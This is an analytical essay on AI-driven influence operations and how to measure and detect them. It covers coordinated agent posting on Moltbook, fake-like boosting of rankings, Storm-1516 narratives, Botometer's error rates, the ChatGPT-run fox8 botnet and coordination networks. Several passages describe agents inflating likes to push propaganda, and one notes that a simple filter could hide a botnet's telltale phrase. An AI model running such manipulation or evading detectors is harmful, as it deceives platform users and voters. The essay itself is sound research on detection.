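10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) analysed 228,684 posts from 17 days on Moltbook, a Reddit-style site where AI agents talk to each other, and found coordinated campaigns that produced thousands of posts within minutes. This is field evidence of how fast agents can post, but not of whether they can persuade people, since the accounts on Moltbook belong to agents that people have set up.

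### Agents in simulations

Simulations let researchers watch agents coordinate without exposing anyone to propaganda. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents with more information about their own influence operation formed tighter networks, wrote more similar posts and shared the same content more consistently. The simulation had only 50 agents, and in such a small network almost all agents can soon be connected to each other.

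Even a much larger simulation would be better evidence about the agents than about the public, because a simulated voter who changes sides shows what a language model predicts a voter would do. A real voter may scroll past the post, or may have chosen a party years ago.

### Is attention the real limit?

Sceptics doubt that cheaper propaganda will have more influence, because people don't have more time to read it. If a user looks at 35 posts in a session, a propaganda network that doubles its output still competes for those 35 places, partly against its own posts. People also have to want the content.

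Much of the evidence supports this. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media with existing audiences. China's long-running Spamouflage network produces huge amounts of material that few real users react to, according to The Ukrainian Week. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

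This evidence has gaps. Anthropic often stopped operations before they could find an audience, and Spamouflage was known for clumsy English, which a language model can fix. In NewsGuard's data, views of Storm-1516's claims about France and Germany rose about as fast as the number of claims. That is hard to explain if readers had no attention left for more claims, although bots can inflate view counts.

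The main reply to the sceptics is that a ranking system can only infer demand from what accounts do, and agents can watch a video to the end, argue in the comments and follow the author just as people can. On X, fake replies could train the model to predict real ones from similar users. Agents with lasting, believable identities could also gain real followers, which fake accounts need before their reposts reach anyone.

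Fake likes from AI agents can greatly increase a post's views, as an invented example shows. Suppose a platform divides each batch of 1,000 views between two posts in proportion to their likes so far. Only 2% of viewers like the first post, which is propaganda, and 10% like the other. After 100 views each, they have 2 likes and 10. Without fake likes, the propaganda would get about 250 of the next 3,000 views. If agents gave it 38 fake likes at the start, it would get about 1,970.

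The propaganda still loses its lead by the end of those 3,000 views, when it has 79 likes, including the fake ones, and the better post has about 113. The sceptics are right that a single purchase of likes eventually stops making up for weak demand, but by then the propaganda has had nearly eight times the audience. Agents that monitored the count could add more likes whenever the lead shrank, as long as the platform kept counting them.

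## How much does manipulation change what people see and discuss?

A campaign's fake accounts can be very active without reaching many real users. Real users may see its posts and never mention them. They may discuss a story without believing it, or believe it and still vote as they would have anyway. Fake activity, exposure, the share of public discussion, and beliefs or votes are therefore four separate outcomes, and a large number for one is weak evidence about the others.

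The published figures about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization whose accounts posed as Americans before the 2016 US election, are easy to confuse. Twitter said that users had viewed the agency's posts 288 million times in two and a half months. Facebook said that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimated that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election. Twitter's figure counts the same person many times, the other two count people who might have seen a post, and none of the three measures how many people changed their minds.

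People also overestimate how much of a discussion is fake. Viral posts claimed that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. These claims involved the German party AfD, Reform UK and the American MAGA movement. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports no notable decline in activity.

### What a place on the trending list adds

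It is hard to measure how many people a trending list brings to a topic, because topics usually trend when something else is already drawing people to them. Someone who posts #SuperBowl may have seen the hashtag on the list or in a friend's post, or may just be watching the game. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Joseph Schlessinger and three colleagues avoided this problem by studying hashtags that organizers had pushed onto Twitter's list with no outside event behind them. They used 418 hashtags from the Turkish attacks, all from July 2019, and 75 from India's general election that year. In India, organizers for the BJP, one of the leading parties, used WhatsApp groups to send volunteers a few hundred ready-made tweets for each hashtag. The volunteers posted them from their own accounts at an agreed time.

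The researchers first removed the campaigns' own tweets, which they recognized by the ready-made texts in India and the random words in Turkey. Some of the remaining users followed an account that had already used the hashtag, so they had probably seen it there. The researchers assumed that everyone else had found it on the trending list. They then counted tweets in five-minute intervals and estimated how much the number jumped when the hashtag reached the list, allowing for growth already under way.

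The number of new tweets rose by 60% to 130%, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute, and the effect faded quickly. Even if it had lasted an hour, it would have added about 60 tweets to hashtags that typically had 693 in Turkey and 5,268 in India. Reaching the top ten in Turkey added about another 4%, which could be due to chance. Only 89 hashtags entered the top fifty and the top ten at different times, so this was a weak test of whether a higher place brings more tweets.

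The estimate for India is probably too low, because once an official BJP account with millions of followers used a hashtag, the method stopped attributing any of those followers' tweets to the trending list, even if they had missed the party's post. Users who found a hashtag through Twitter's ranked feed would instead inflate the estimate. The study also couldn't count people who saw a trend but didn't tweet about it. If one reader in a thousand tweets, one extra tweet a minute means a thousand readers a minute, but only Twitter could have known the real ratio. One of the researchers, Dean Eckles, was a paid consultant to Twitter while the team was revising the paper.

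The trending list did reach different people. Users who seemed to have found the hashtag through it were less active and less well connected than those who had seen it from someone they followed. In India, about 40% of these users' followers were exposed to the hashtag through them, compared with 20% for the other group. A party whose supporters mostly follow each other can use the list to reach people outside that circle, even if few of those people respond.

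### Eleven invented stories about Zelenskyy

Narrative laundering is an attempt to change what people talk about. In *State-sponsored agenda setting*, Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) measured how much of the discussion of Ukraine's president was about stories invented by Storm-1516, the Russian network behind the yacht story. They studied 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024 that accused Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, of buying luxury goods or property. One story, described in Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*, claimed that Zelenska spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery and got a shop employee fired. Readers in Nigeria could find it on the news website *The Nation*.

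These stories are unusually easy to track by keyword, without reading each post. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, for example, and it is hard to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier". For each story, the researchers calculated what share of all X posts mentioning Zelenskyy or Zelenska also contained the story's keywords. They did this for the four weeks before the story appeared, the week starting the day it appeared, and the four weeks after that. They made a similar calculation from Google's index of worldwide searches.

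They also used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify a random sample of 40,000 posts about the couple by whether each post implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt, rebutted such a claim or did neither. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, from the four weeks before each story.

| Period | Posts on X with the story's keywords | Posts on X implying corruption | Google searches with the story's keywords |
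|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level before the story | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Fourth week | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Fifth week | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Linvill rounds the 7.6 points to "about 8%" and says any marketing company would celebrate such a share. The keyword share rose after all 11 stories, but with so few stories, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 11 points. The effect was brief. After the first week, the only rises clearly distinguishable from zero were in keywords in the second week and in searches in the second and third weeks.

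The searches suggest that real people were paying attention, since there is no obvious reason fake accounts on X would generate Google searches. They don't show that people believed the story, because someone who searches for Zelenskyy and a Bugatti may be checking whether it is true.

A story's share of the discussion also depends on how many posts there are in total. Posts about Zelenskyy averaged about 75,000 a day but fell to around 15,000 on the quietest days. If 10,000 posts mention an invented story, they make up 1.9% of the discussion in an average week, but would make up 9.5% in a week when every day was as slow as the quietest days. The study gave each story equal weight, so a few stories released in quiet weeks could raise the average share considerably.

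### Is the 8% too high?

The average of 7.6 points may be too high because the 11 stories were all well documented. The researchers seem to have taken the known stories about luxury purchases, whether or not they succeeded, but a story that nobody noticed is less likely to become known as a Russian invention. If another 11 such stories had drawn no attention, the average across all 22 would be 3.8 points.

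The selection matters more for claims about Storm-1516 as a whole. The network released at least 65 stories in those 18 months, and the 11 make up 17% of them. Warren and colleagues calculate that if the others were equally effective, the campaign influenced roughly 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics throughout the period. If the other 54 had no effect, the average for all 65 would be 1.3 points per story. A story about a Bugatti is probably easier to remember and repeat than most, so the actual effect is likely between these two estimates.

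Rebuttals may also inflate the 8%. The keyword count includes posts that call the Bugatti story a lie, so it measures discussion of the story rather than support for it. But rebuttals seem to have been rare. Over the whole period, the language model classified 10.3% of the sampled posts as implying corruption and only 0.3% as rebutting such claims. Assuming every week had the same number of posts, rebuttals would have made up only about 2% of posts in the 11 release weeks even if all of them had appeared then.

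The model made mistakes, though. It agreed with human coders on 73% of 299 test posts. It processed only a post's text, so it could miss a rebuttal that depended on a picture or an earlier post. But missed rebuttals could explain the 8% only if the model missed most of them.

Its results also suggest that the invented stories added to other accusations against Zelenskyy rather than merely replacing them, because the share of posts implying corruption rose from 10.2% to 17%. It is less certain that the campaign caused this rise than that it caused the rise in keywords. Only the invented story can explain a sudden interest in Cartier, but talk of corruption could have increased anyway if the operators released stories when Congress was already arguing about aid to Ukraine. Averaged over all 78 weeks, the 11 surges raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point.

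### Who saw Russian posts in 2016

To find out whether such campaigns change beliefs, researchers need to know what individual people saw and what they thought before and after. Eady and colleagues had this information for 1,496 American Twitter users. YouGov surveyed these users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and afterwards asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected the posts of every account these users followed, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for those from accounts Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

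One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of four Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none in any week of that month. Most of the Russian posts reached respondents through reposts by ordinary accounts they followed. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that average exposure to problematic content is high as one of three common misperceptions.

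Exposure was also concentrated among people the campaign had little need to persuade. Self-described strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or Independents did.

Respondents with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move measurably towards Donald Trump's positions on eight issues, including tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. They also did not come to see the two candidates as further apart. The estimated change in Trump's vote was a loss of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78.

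These results rule out large effects but not small ones. For 17 of the 18 measures of opinion, the data exclude a link stronger than 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect of X's feed algorithm at 0.12, so this study could have missed an effect of that size. The Russian posts were not assigned at random, so the people who received them may have differed from others in ways that could hide an effect or create a false one. The researchers also knew only which posts were available in each feed, not which ones people read. Since a few heavy recipients drove the estimates, the results don't show what would have happened if undecided voters had received the same posts.

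### How far coordinated accounts could reach

Researchers can't ethically flood a real network with bots, so some use simulations. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) simulated several tactics on a network based on real data. An earlier version of the work, *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), used an artificial network.

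In the 2019 version, each simulated person has a short feed of recent posts from the accounts they follow. At each step, someone either writes a new post or reposts one from their feed, and they are more likely to repost one that looks appealing. Posts by people are as good as they look, but posts by bots are worthless even though they look at least as appealing as people's posts do.

The average quality of the posts in circulation dropped sharply once people followed about 1% of the bots. Above that level, making the bots' posts more appealing made little difference. Getting popular users to follow the bots did little more damage than recruiting followers at random. When the bots had many followers, it did less damage, because the low-quality posts were concentrated in the feeds of a few popular users and other people saw relatively few of them.

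A 1% threshold is higher than it sounds, because if there are 1,000 bots, the average person has to follow ten of them. The Russian campaign of 2016 probably fell far short of this for most Twitter users, since the median respondent in the study by Eady and colleagues had no Russian posts in a typical week. The model also has no ranking algorithm and no moderators who remove bots, so it is weaker evidence for a 1% threshold on any real platform than for the claim that gaining followers matters more than writing clever posts.

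Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, developed a way to judge how much coordinated accounts contributed to the spread of a real post. They map the reposts as a tree and count the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. They then compare this count with the highest that the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved anywhere in that tree. Suppose Ben, Carla and David repost Anna's post, five more people repost it from Ben, and one reposts it from Carla. If only Carla's account is coordinated, its influence is one. In Ben's position it would have been five, so Carla's account achieved 20% of the maximum.

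The researchers applied this to 4,116 repost trees from the 2019 UK general election. In the larger trees, coordinated accounts typically achieved about 10% of the maximum, which doesn't mean that they reached 10% of users. Some of these accounts may have been real enthusiasts, because the researchers identified them only by their similar behaviour. The researchers also had to partly guess the shape of the trees, because Twitter's data credited every repost to the original author. They assumed that each person had reposted from the account that had shared the post most recently, among those the person followed.

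State-run operations looked more capable. The researchers knew which accounts had reposted which others in these networks, but not the path each post took, so they simulated how a post would spread if it started from the operation's accounts and each contact had a 30% chance of passing it on. In most of the Iranian operations, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the simulated post spread further than if it had started from an equal number of the network's most central accounts. Operations from Russia, China and Thailand generally did less well.

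This measures how far a post could have spread rather than how far any post did. The networks also came from data about the operations and other users who had posted the same hashtags. In the United Arab Emirates network, 37% of the accounts belonged to the operation. Such accounts may be central in a network collected around them without being central on Twitter as a whole. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (2026), based on 25 million tweets from seven state campaigns, lists as a myth the idea that such operations make their own posts go viral.

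### Why discussion can change more than beliefs

The results for Zelenskyy and for the 2016 election are compatible, partly because the two campaigns worked differently. The Internet Research Agency relied on fake accounts, while Storm-1516 mainly paid influencers who already had large followings. Viginum, the French government agency that tracks foreign manipulation, examined 77 of Storm-1516's stories and found no widespread use of bots to promote them.

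A story can also make up a large share of the posts on one topic but a tiny share of what anyone sees. Suppose 1% of the posts in a person's feed are about Zelenskyy, and 8% of those mention an invented purchase. That is one post in 1,250, so a person who sees 35 posts a session would see one about every 36 sessions, which is unlikely to change many opinions about a war. People who see more of these posts may need no persuading because, as Linvill explains, the campaign places its stories in communities that want to believe them. A thousand people who already distrust Zelenskyy can post heavily about invented yacht purchases without any of them changing their minds.

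Warren and colleagues argue that comparing people who saw the original posts with people who didn't may also understate a campaign's effect. Suppose a story is discussed so widely that it lowers everyone's opinion of Zelenskyy by two points, and by another half point among those who saw the original post. The comparison would find only the half-point effect. This is a fair reason not to treat the 2016 results as proof that such campaigns are harmless, but it isn't evidence that the wider effect exists.

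They also argue that a campaign can succeed without changing any voter's beliefs. Earlier research on Twitter found that legislators tend to follow the issues their supporters discuss, so politicians who see constant talk of corruption may conclude that their voters oppose aid to Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story and attacked anyone who voted to fund Ukraine. But politicians who already oppose aid can use such a story to argue their case without being influenced by it, and the researchers didn't test whether any legislator changed position. They note that support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans but not among Democrats, which could have many causes besides Storm-1516.

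Publicity about a campaign can have its own effects. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's 2016 operation may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could have made them more willing to believe later claims of election fraud. Their comparison couldn't have detected this, because people heard about the operation in the news whether or not its posts had appeared in their feeds.

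## Can a single account be identified as a bot?

The study of Russian posts in 2016 could rely on a list of accounts that Twitter had already linked to foreign governments. Outsiders rarely have such a list, so they have to infer from an account's profile and posts whether software runs it. For nine years, many researchers used Botometer, a program from Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts on how much they resembled bots. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, released in May 2014. By 2022 people were sending Botometer about a quarter of a million queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide by its developers.

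### How a bot classifier works

A bot classifier learns from accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. Botometer's developers used more than a dozen collections of such accounts. Researchers had judged some accounts by reading their posts, bought others from sellers of fake followers, and taken others from a directory of openly declared bots. Many of the human examples were celebrities' accounts.

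Botometer collected each account's 200 most recent tweets, and tweets that mentioned it, and turned them into more than 1,000 numbers called features. Some features describe the profile, such as the account's age and whether it still has the default picture. Others describe when the account posts, what words it uses, how emotional they are and whom it interacts with.

The classifier consists of many decision trees, each of which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. A tree might check whether an account is less than a month old, and then whether it follows ten times as many accounts as follow it. Each tree ends in a vote for "bot" or "human". If 70 of 100 trees vote "bot", the score is 0.7. Because fake followers and spam bots stand out in different ways, Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues trained a separate set of trees for each kind of bot (*Detection of Novel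 Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, 2020). Their fourth version of Botometer used the result from whichever set was most confident.

An account with a score of 0.7 is more bot-like than one with 0.3, but the score doesn't mean it has a 70% chance of being a bot. To count bots, researchers have to choose a threshold, and the choice can reverse the result. Yang and colleagues compared tweets about Apple shares with tweets about two cryptocurrencies. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets, but at 0.7 they had posted a larger share of the Apple tweets. Many of the cryptocurrency scores were around 0.6, while more of the Apple scores were close to 1.

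Botometer needed fresh data from Twitter for every score, so it stopped producing new scores this way in 2023, when Twitter ended free access for researchers. Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) now runs a replacement, Botometer X. According to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, it looks up old scores based on data from before June 2023. The university's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. Anyone who looks up an account today gets a score more than three years old, even if the account has changed hands since.

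### Why most flagged accounts can be human

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bots and clears 95% of humans, and somebody runs it on 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots. It flags 450 of the 500 bots, but also 475 of the 9,500 humans. Fewer than half of the flagged accounts are bots, even though the detector classifies nearly 95% of all accounts correctly.

The result depends heavily on how common bots are:

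| Bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 15% | 1,350 | 425 | 76% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Developers often test bot detectors on about as many bots as humans, which hides how many humans the detectors would flag in a population where bots are rare. In its developers' tests, the fourth version of Botometer gave a random bot a higher score than a random human 99% of the time, an excellent result that doesn't measure those false alarms.

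The total can be useful even if the individual labels aren't. A researcher who knows the detector's error rates can work backwards:

true share of bots = (share flagged − share of humans wrongly flagged) ÷ (share of bots caught − share of humans wrongly flagged)

In the example with 5% bots, the detector flags 9.25% of accounts, and (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) gives the correct 5%. This works only if the error rates are right for the accounts being checked.

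Botometer also estimated the probability that an account was a bot, adjusted for how common bots were on Twitter. Yang and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.96 and a probability of 90%, meaning that 10% of accounts with at least that score are human. They call this a false positive rate of 10%, but the term normally means the share of humans that a detector flags. In the example with 5% bots, the false positive rate in this usual sense is 5%, while humans make up 51% of the flagged accounts.

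### Politicians who looked like bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer's third version on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half were easy cases, either members of the US Congress and the German parliament or openly declared bots. The rest came from data labelled by Botometer's developers. They collected scores daily for three months in 2019, then reweighted the sample so that 15% of the accounts were bots, in line with an earlier estimate for Twitter.

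At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. When all the humans in the sample were German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Scores also changed from day to day, and 27% of the mostly English-language declared bots crossed the threshold during the three months.

Botometer could produce these results while misclassifying only a small share of humans. Among 10,000 accounts with 1,500 bots, it would flag about 300 bots and 210 humans, or 2.5% of the humans. Someone who counted the flagged accounts would estimate that about 5% of all accounts were bots, when the true figure was 15%, even though 210 of the 510 flagged accounts belonged to humans.

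The developers suggested that some of the German politicians might really have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians Botometer had flagged and found one who had, whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted.

The fourth version addressed the criticism better. In tests by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, mostly on datasets they had left out of its training, it caught an average of 84% of bots, up from 42%, and 64% of the accounts it flagged were bots, up from 52%.

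The base-rate problem remained. The largest of these tests combined 9,432 bots with 8,862 humans. The new version caught 86% of the bots, and 70% of the accounts it flagged were bots, which implies that it also flagged about 39% of the humans. With the same error rates, in a sample of 10,000 accounts with 5% bots, it would flag 430 bots and about 3,700 humans. It would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary users, because most of the humans in the test came from a collection of accounts that posted heavily about stocks.

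Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots. They defined a social bot as an automated account that a malicious actor uses to manipulate public opinion, and found none. Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, object that Gallwitz and Kreil classed accounts that automatically post news headlines as human. Botometer's developers count any partly automated account as a bot. Both sides can be right about the same account, since a newswire's headline feed is automated but doesn't manipulate anyone. A high bot count in a political discussion is therefore weak evidence of manipulation.

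### Datasets that one question can solve

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, traced the weakness of bot detectors to their training data. In one of the most widely used datasets, they could separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy by checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake". The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, so the test distinguished accounts by how researchers had found them, not by whether a person ran them. In another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five points below the best published classifier. That dataset's creators had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

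A classifier can score very well on such data without learning anything that applies to other bots. Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on all but one of ten datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 50%. On six of the ten datasets, the classifiers scored between 52% and 57%. The two highest scores, 83% and 84%, were on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with others.

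Cresci and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's developers, reply that it's unfair to compare a rule built for one dataset with a general tool. They also point out that Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts. They argue that nobody could collect a complete and unbiased dataset anyway, because bots from the same operator tend to resemble each other and undiscovered bots can't be included. This explains well why the datasets are flawed, but it's also a reason to distrust accuracy figures based on them. The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Cresci and colleagues themselves write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem".

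### Accounts written by language models

Botometer's training data predated ChatGPT. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrencies. Yang and Menczer named the network fox8 after one of the websites it linked to.

Yang and Menczer found fox8 because its operator was careless. The accounts sometimes posted ChatGPT's standard refusal, which included the words "as an AI language model". The researchers searched for this phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 by hand and concluded that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious news sites, which led the researchers to fox8's 1,140 accounts.

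The fox8 accounts looked ordinary individually. Most were over seven years old, and on average they had 74 followers and 150 tweets. They posted stolen selfies, replied to others and sometimes chatted with each other. Botometer detected almost none of them, and Yang and Menczer say that even experts can't easily identify such accounts by examining them one at a time. An operator who used a simple filter to catch the telltale phrase might have escaped notice.

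Yang and Menczer also tried software that detects AI-written text. GPTZero gave nearly all of the network's posts a probability close to zero of being AI-written. A detector from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did better when the researchers averaged its scores over each account's tweets. Its F1 score was 0.84 on the 1,140 bots and an equal number of human accounts. This measure combines the share of bots caught with the share of flagged accounts that are bots, and a perfect detector scores 1.

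The method failed on ordinary Twitter users. With the same threshold, it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen".

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, look instead at how much an account's behaviour changes. They write its activity as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply. They cut the string into pieces and measure how much the pieces differ, from 0 for the same mix of actions to 1 for no actions in common.

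In a simplified example, a user makes two replies, a post and a repost, then two replies and two posts. The distance between these two pieces is about 0.13. An account that switches from four replies to four reposts scores 1, and one that only posts scores 0. Human accounts typically scored between 0.1 and 0.3, while bots often changed either very little or a great deal. The fox8 accounts' actions looked human by this measure, but the kind of content they posted changed more than humans' did.

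Ariyarathne and colleagues report good accuracy, but the human accounts they compared with fox8 posted their tweets years before ChatGPT existed. Some of that accuracy could come from differences between the two periods rather than between bots and humans, much as the earthquake question separated two projects. All the data in the study also predate July 2023, when Twitter became X, so this 2026 test can't show how well the method would detect current AI agents.

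Human judgment can also be biased. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to think accounts they disagree with are bots. *You are a Bot!* (2023), a study of Twitter users who accused each other of being bots, warns researchers against using such accusations to train or test detectors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser believed that experienced researchers could still identify bots by combining classifiers with manual investigation, but they wrote this in 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

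### One in four replies about Georgia

Public estimates of how common bots are differ widely, partly because they count different things. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company said bots made up less than 5% of its monetizable users, and Musk said the share was much higher. A 2018 Pew study that used Botometer estimated that automated accounts posted two thirds of tweets linking to popular websites. Twitter and Pew could both be right, because a small number of automated accounts can post most of the links.

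Cyabra, a company that looks for signs of online manipulation, estimated that during periods of Georgia's 2026 race for governor, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported the estimate on 2 November, the day before the US midterms. The accounts attacked both candidates, but Cyabra didn't establish who ran them, whether they were in the United States or why they targeted both sides.

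The reliability of this figure depends mainly on how often Cyabra's method flags real people in the same conversations. Suppose the method catches 90% of inauthentic replies and flags 25% of all replies. Then about 24% of all replies are inauthentic if it wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, but only 7% are if it wrongly flags 20%. Independent reviewers could best check this by examining a random sample of both flagged and unflagged accounts. Error rates measured on other topics might be misleading, since real supporters may also post dozens of quick, angry replies during a debate.

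The reader would also need to know what Cyabra means by "inauthentic", which could include people with invented names as well as bots. One in four replies could also come from far fewer than one in four accounts. If 50 of 1,000 accounts are fake and post 19 replies each, while the other 950 post three each, the fake accounts are 5% of the total but post 25% of the replies.

The result also depends on which conversations were sampled. Cyabra's chief marketing officer, David Low, said that the accounts seek out inflammatory conversations and respond to them, so a sample of heated threads would contain a larger share of these accounts than the discussion of the race as a whole. "As many as" also suggests a peak, so the average over the campaign may be much lower. It would help to see the same method's result for a local football match, where few people have a reason to run fake accounts.

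Cyabra also said that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other. This evidence is about groups of accounts and doesn't show that software ran them. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri, 2026) identified 306 accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts about Covid research within half an hour of each other, but found no evidence of automation.

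### Where an account appears to be

Since November 2025, X has shown the country or region where an account appears to be based. This is little help in identifying bots, because a bot can run in the place its profile names and real people sometimes post from abroad. But a reader has good reason to doubt an account whose profile describes a nurse in Atlanta if it appears to be based on another continent.

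Such a mismatch could be strong evidence when combined with a classifier. In the example with 5% bots, the detector flagged 450 bots and 475 humans. Suppose 30% of these bots, but only 1% of these humans, appear to be in a different country from the one they claim. That leaves 135 bots and about five humans, so 97% of the flagged accounts with a mismatch are bots. The other 315 flagged bots have no mismatch, but their operators may have hidden their location by connecting through a server in the country they claim to be in.

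## Can coordination be detected when each account looks ordinary?

The ChatGPT-run fox8 accounts, which Botometer missed almost entirely, were much easier to find as a group. Ariyarathne and colleagues tested two group methods on a sample that was half fox8 bots and half humans. One method looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts, and the other looked for accounts that posted at the same times. Each reached an F1 score of 0.99. The test was easy because the human accounts came from older, unrelated projects and had little chance of matching each other. The idea behind the methods is still sound, because accounts that promote the same thing will usually resemble each other in some way, even if an operator gives each one a plausible profile and history.

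### Building a similarity network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that many later studies have adapted. A researcher first guesses what traces accounts under common control would share, such as links, images, retweets or posting times. The researcher then records which accounts left which traces, drops accounts that have posted too little to judge, and calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. Connecting the most similar pairs produces clusters of accounts, which the researcher inspects by hand.

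A common measure is cosine similarity. If each account shares an item at most once, the formula is:

similarity = items both accounts shared ÷ √(items the first shared × items the second shared)

Two accounts that each share 10 items, with 8 in common, have a similarity of 8 ÷ √(10 × 10) = 0.8. If the second account had shared 40 items, the similarity would be 8 ÷ √(10 × 40) = 0.4.

A similarity of 0.8 is stronger evidence of coordination if the eight items the accounts have in common are obscure links than if they are popular headlines, so researchers usually give rare items more weight. One common weight is the natural logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that five of them shared gets a weight of 7.6, and a headline that 5,000 shared gets 0.7. Each item then counts in proportion to the square of its weight. The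 similarity rises above 0.99 if the eight items are obscure links and the rest are headlines, and falls to 0.03 if the reverse is true.

If only 12 headlines are circulating, any two people who each share 10 of them must have at least 8 in common. If they each picked 10 links at random from 1,000, the chance of 8 or more matches would be less than one in a quadrillion. Weighting the links doesn't help when both accounts share only the 12 headlines, because the weights are equal and cancel out, which leaves the similarity at 0.8.

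Timing can help distinguish coordination from coincidence. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes the reasoning behind an earlier method, which is that several accounts may well share the same link but are unlikely to do so repeatedly within a short time unless they coordinate. One search for propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization, linked accounts that had retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its publication.

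Pacheco and colleagues applied their method to five sets of Twitter data. In one, they looked for accounts that passed usernames around and found six that had shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraisers to collect money from both sides. In another set, they compared images about the 2019 Hong Kong protests and found 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against. They could check bot scores in three of the five cases. In two of those, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for bots would have missed them.

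### Telling a match from a coincidence

The researcher still has to decide how similar two accounts must be to be linked. In three of their cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept only the most similar 0.5% or 1% of pairs. This removes most weak matches, but some pairs will always be in the top 1%, even on a platform where nobody is running a campaign. Pacheco and colleagues left a formal comparison with chance to future work.

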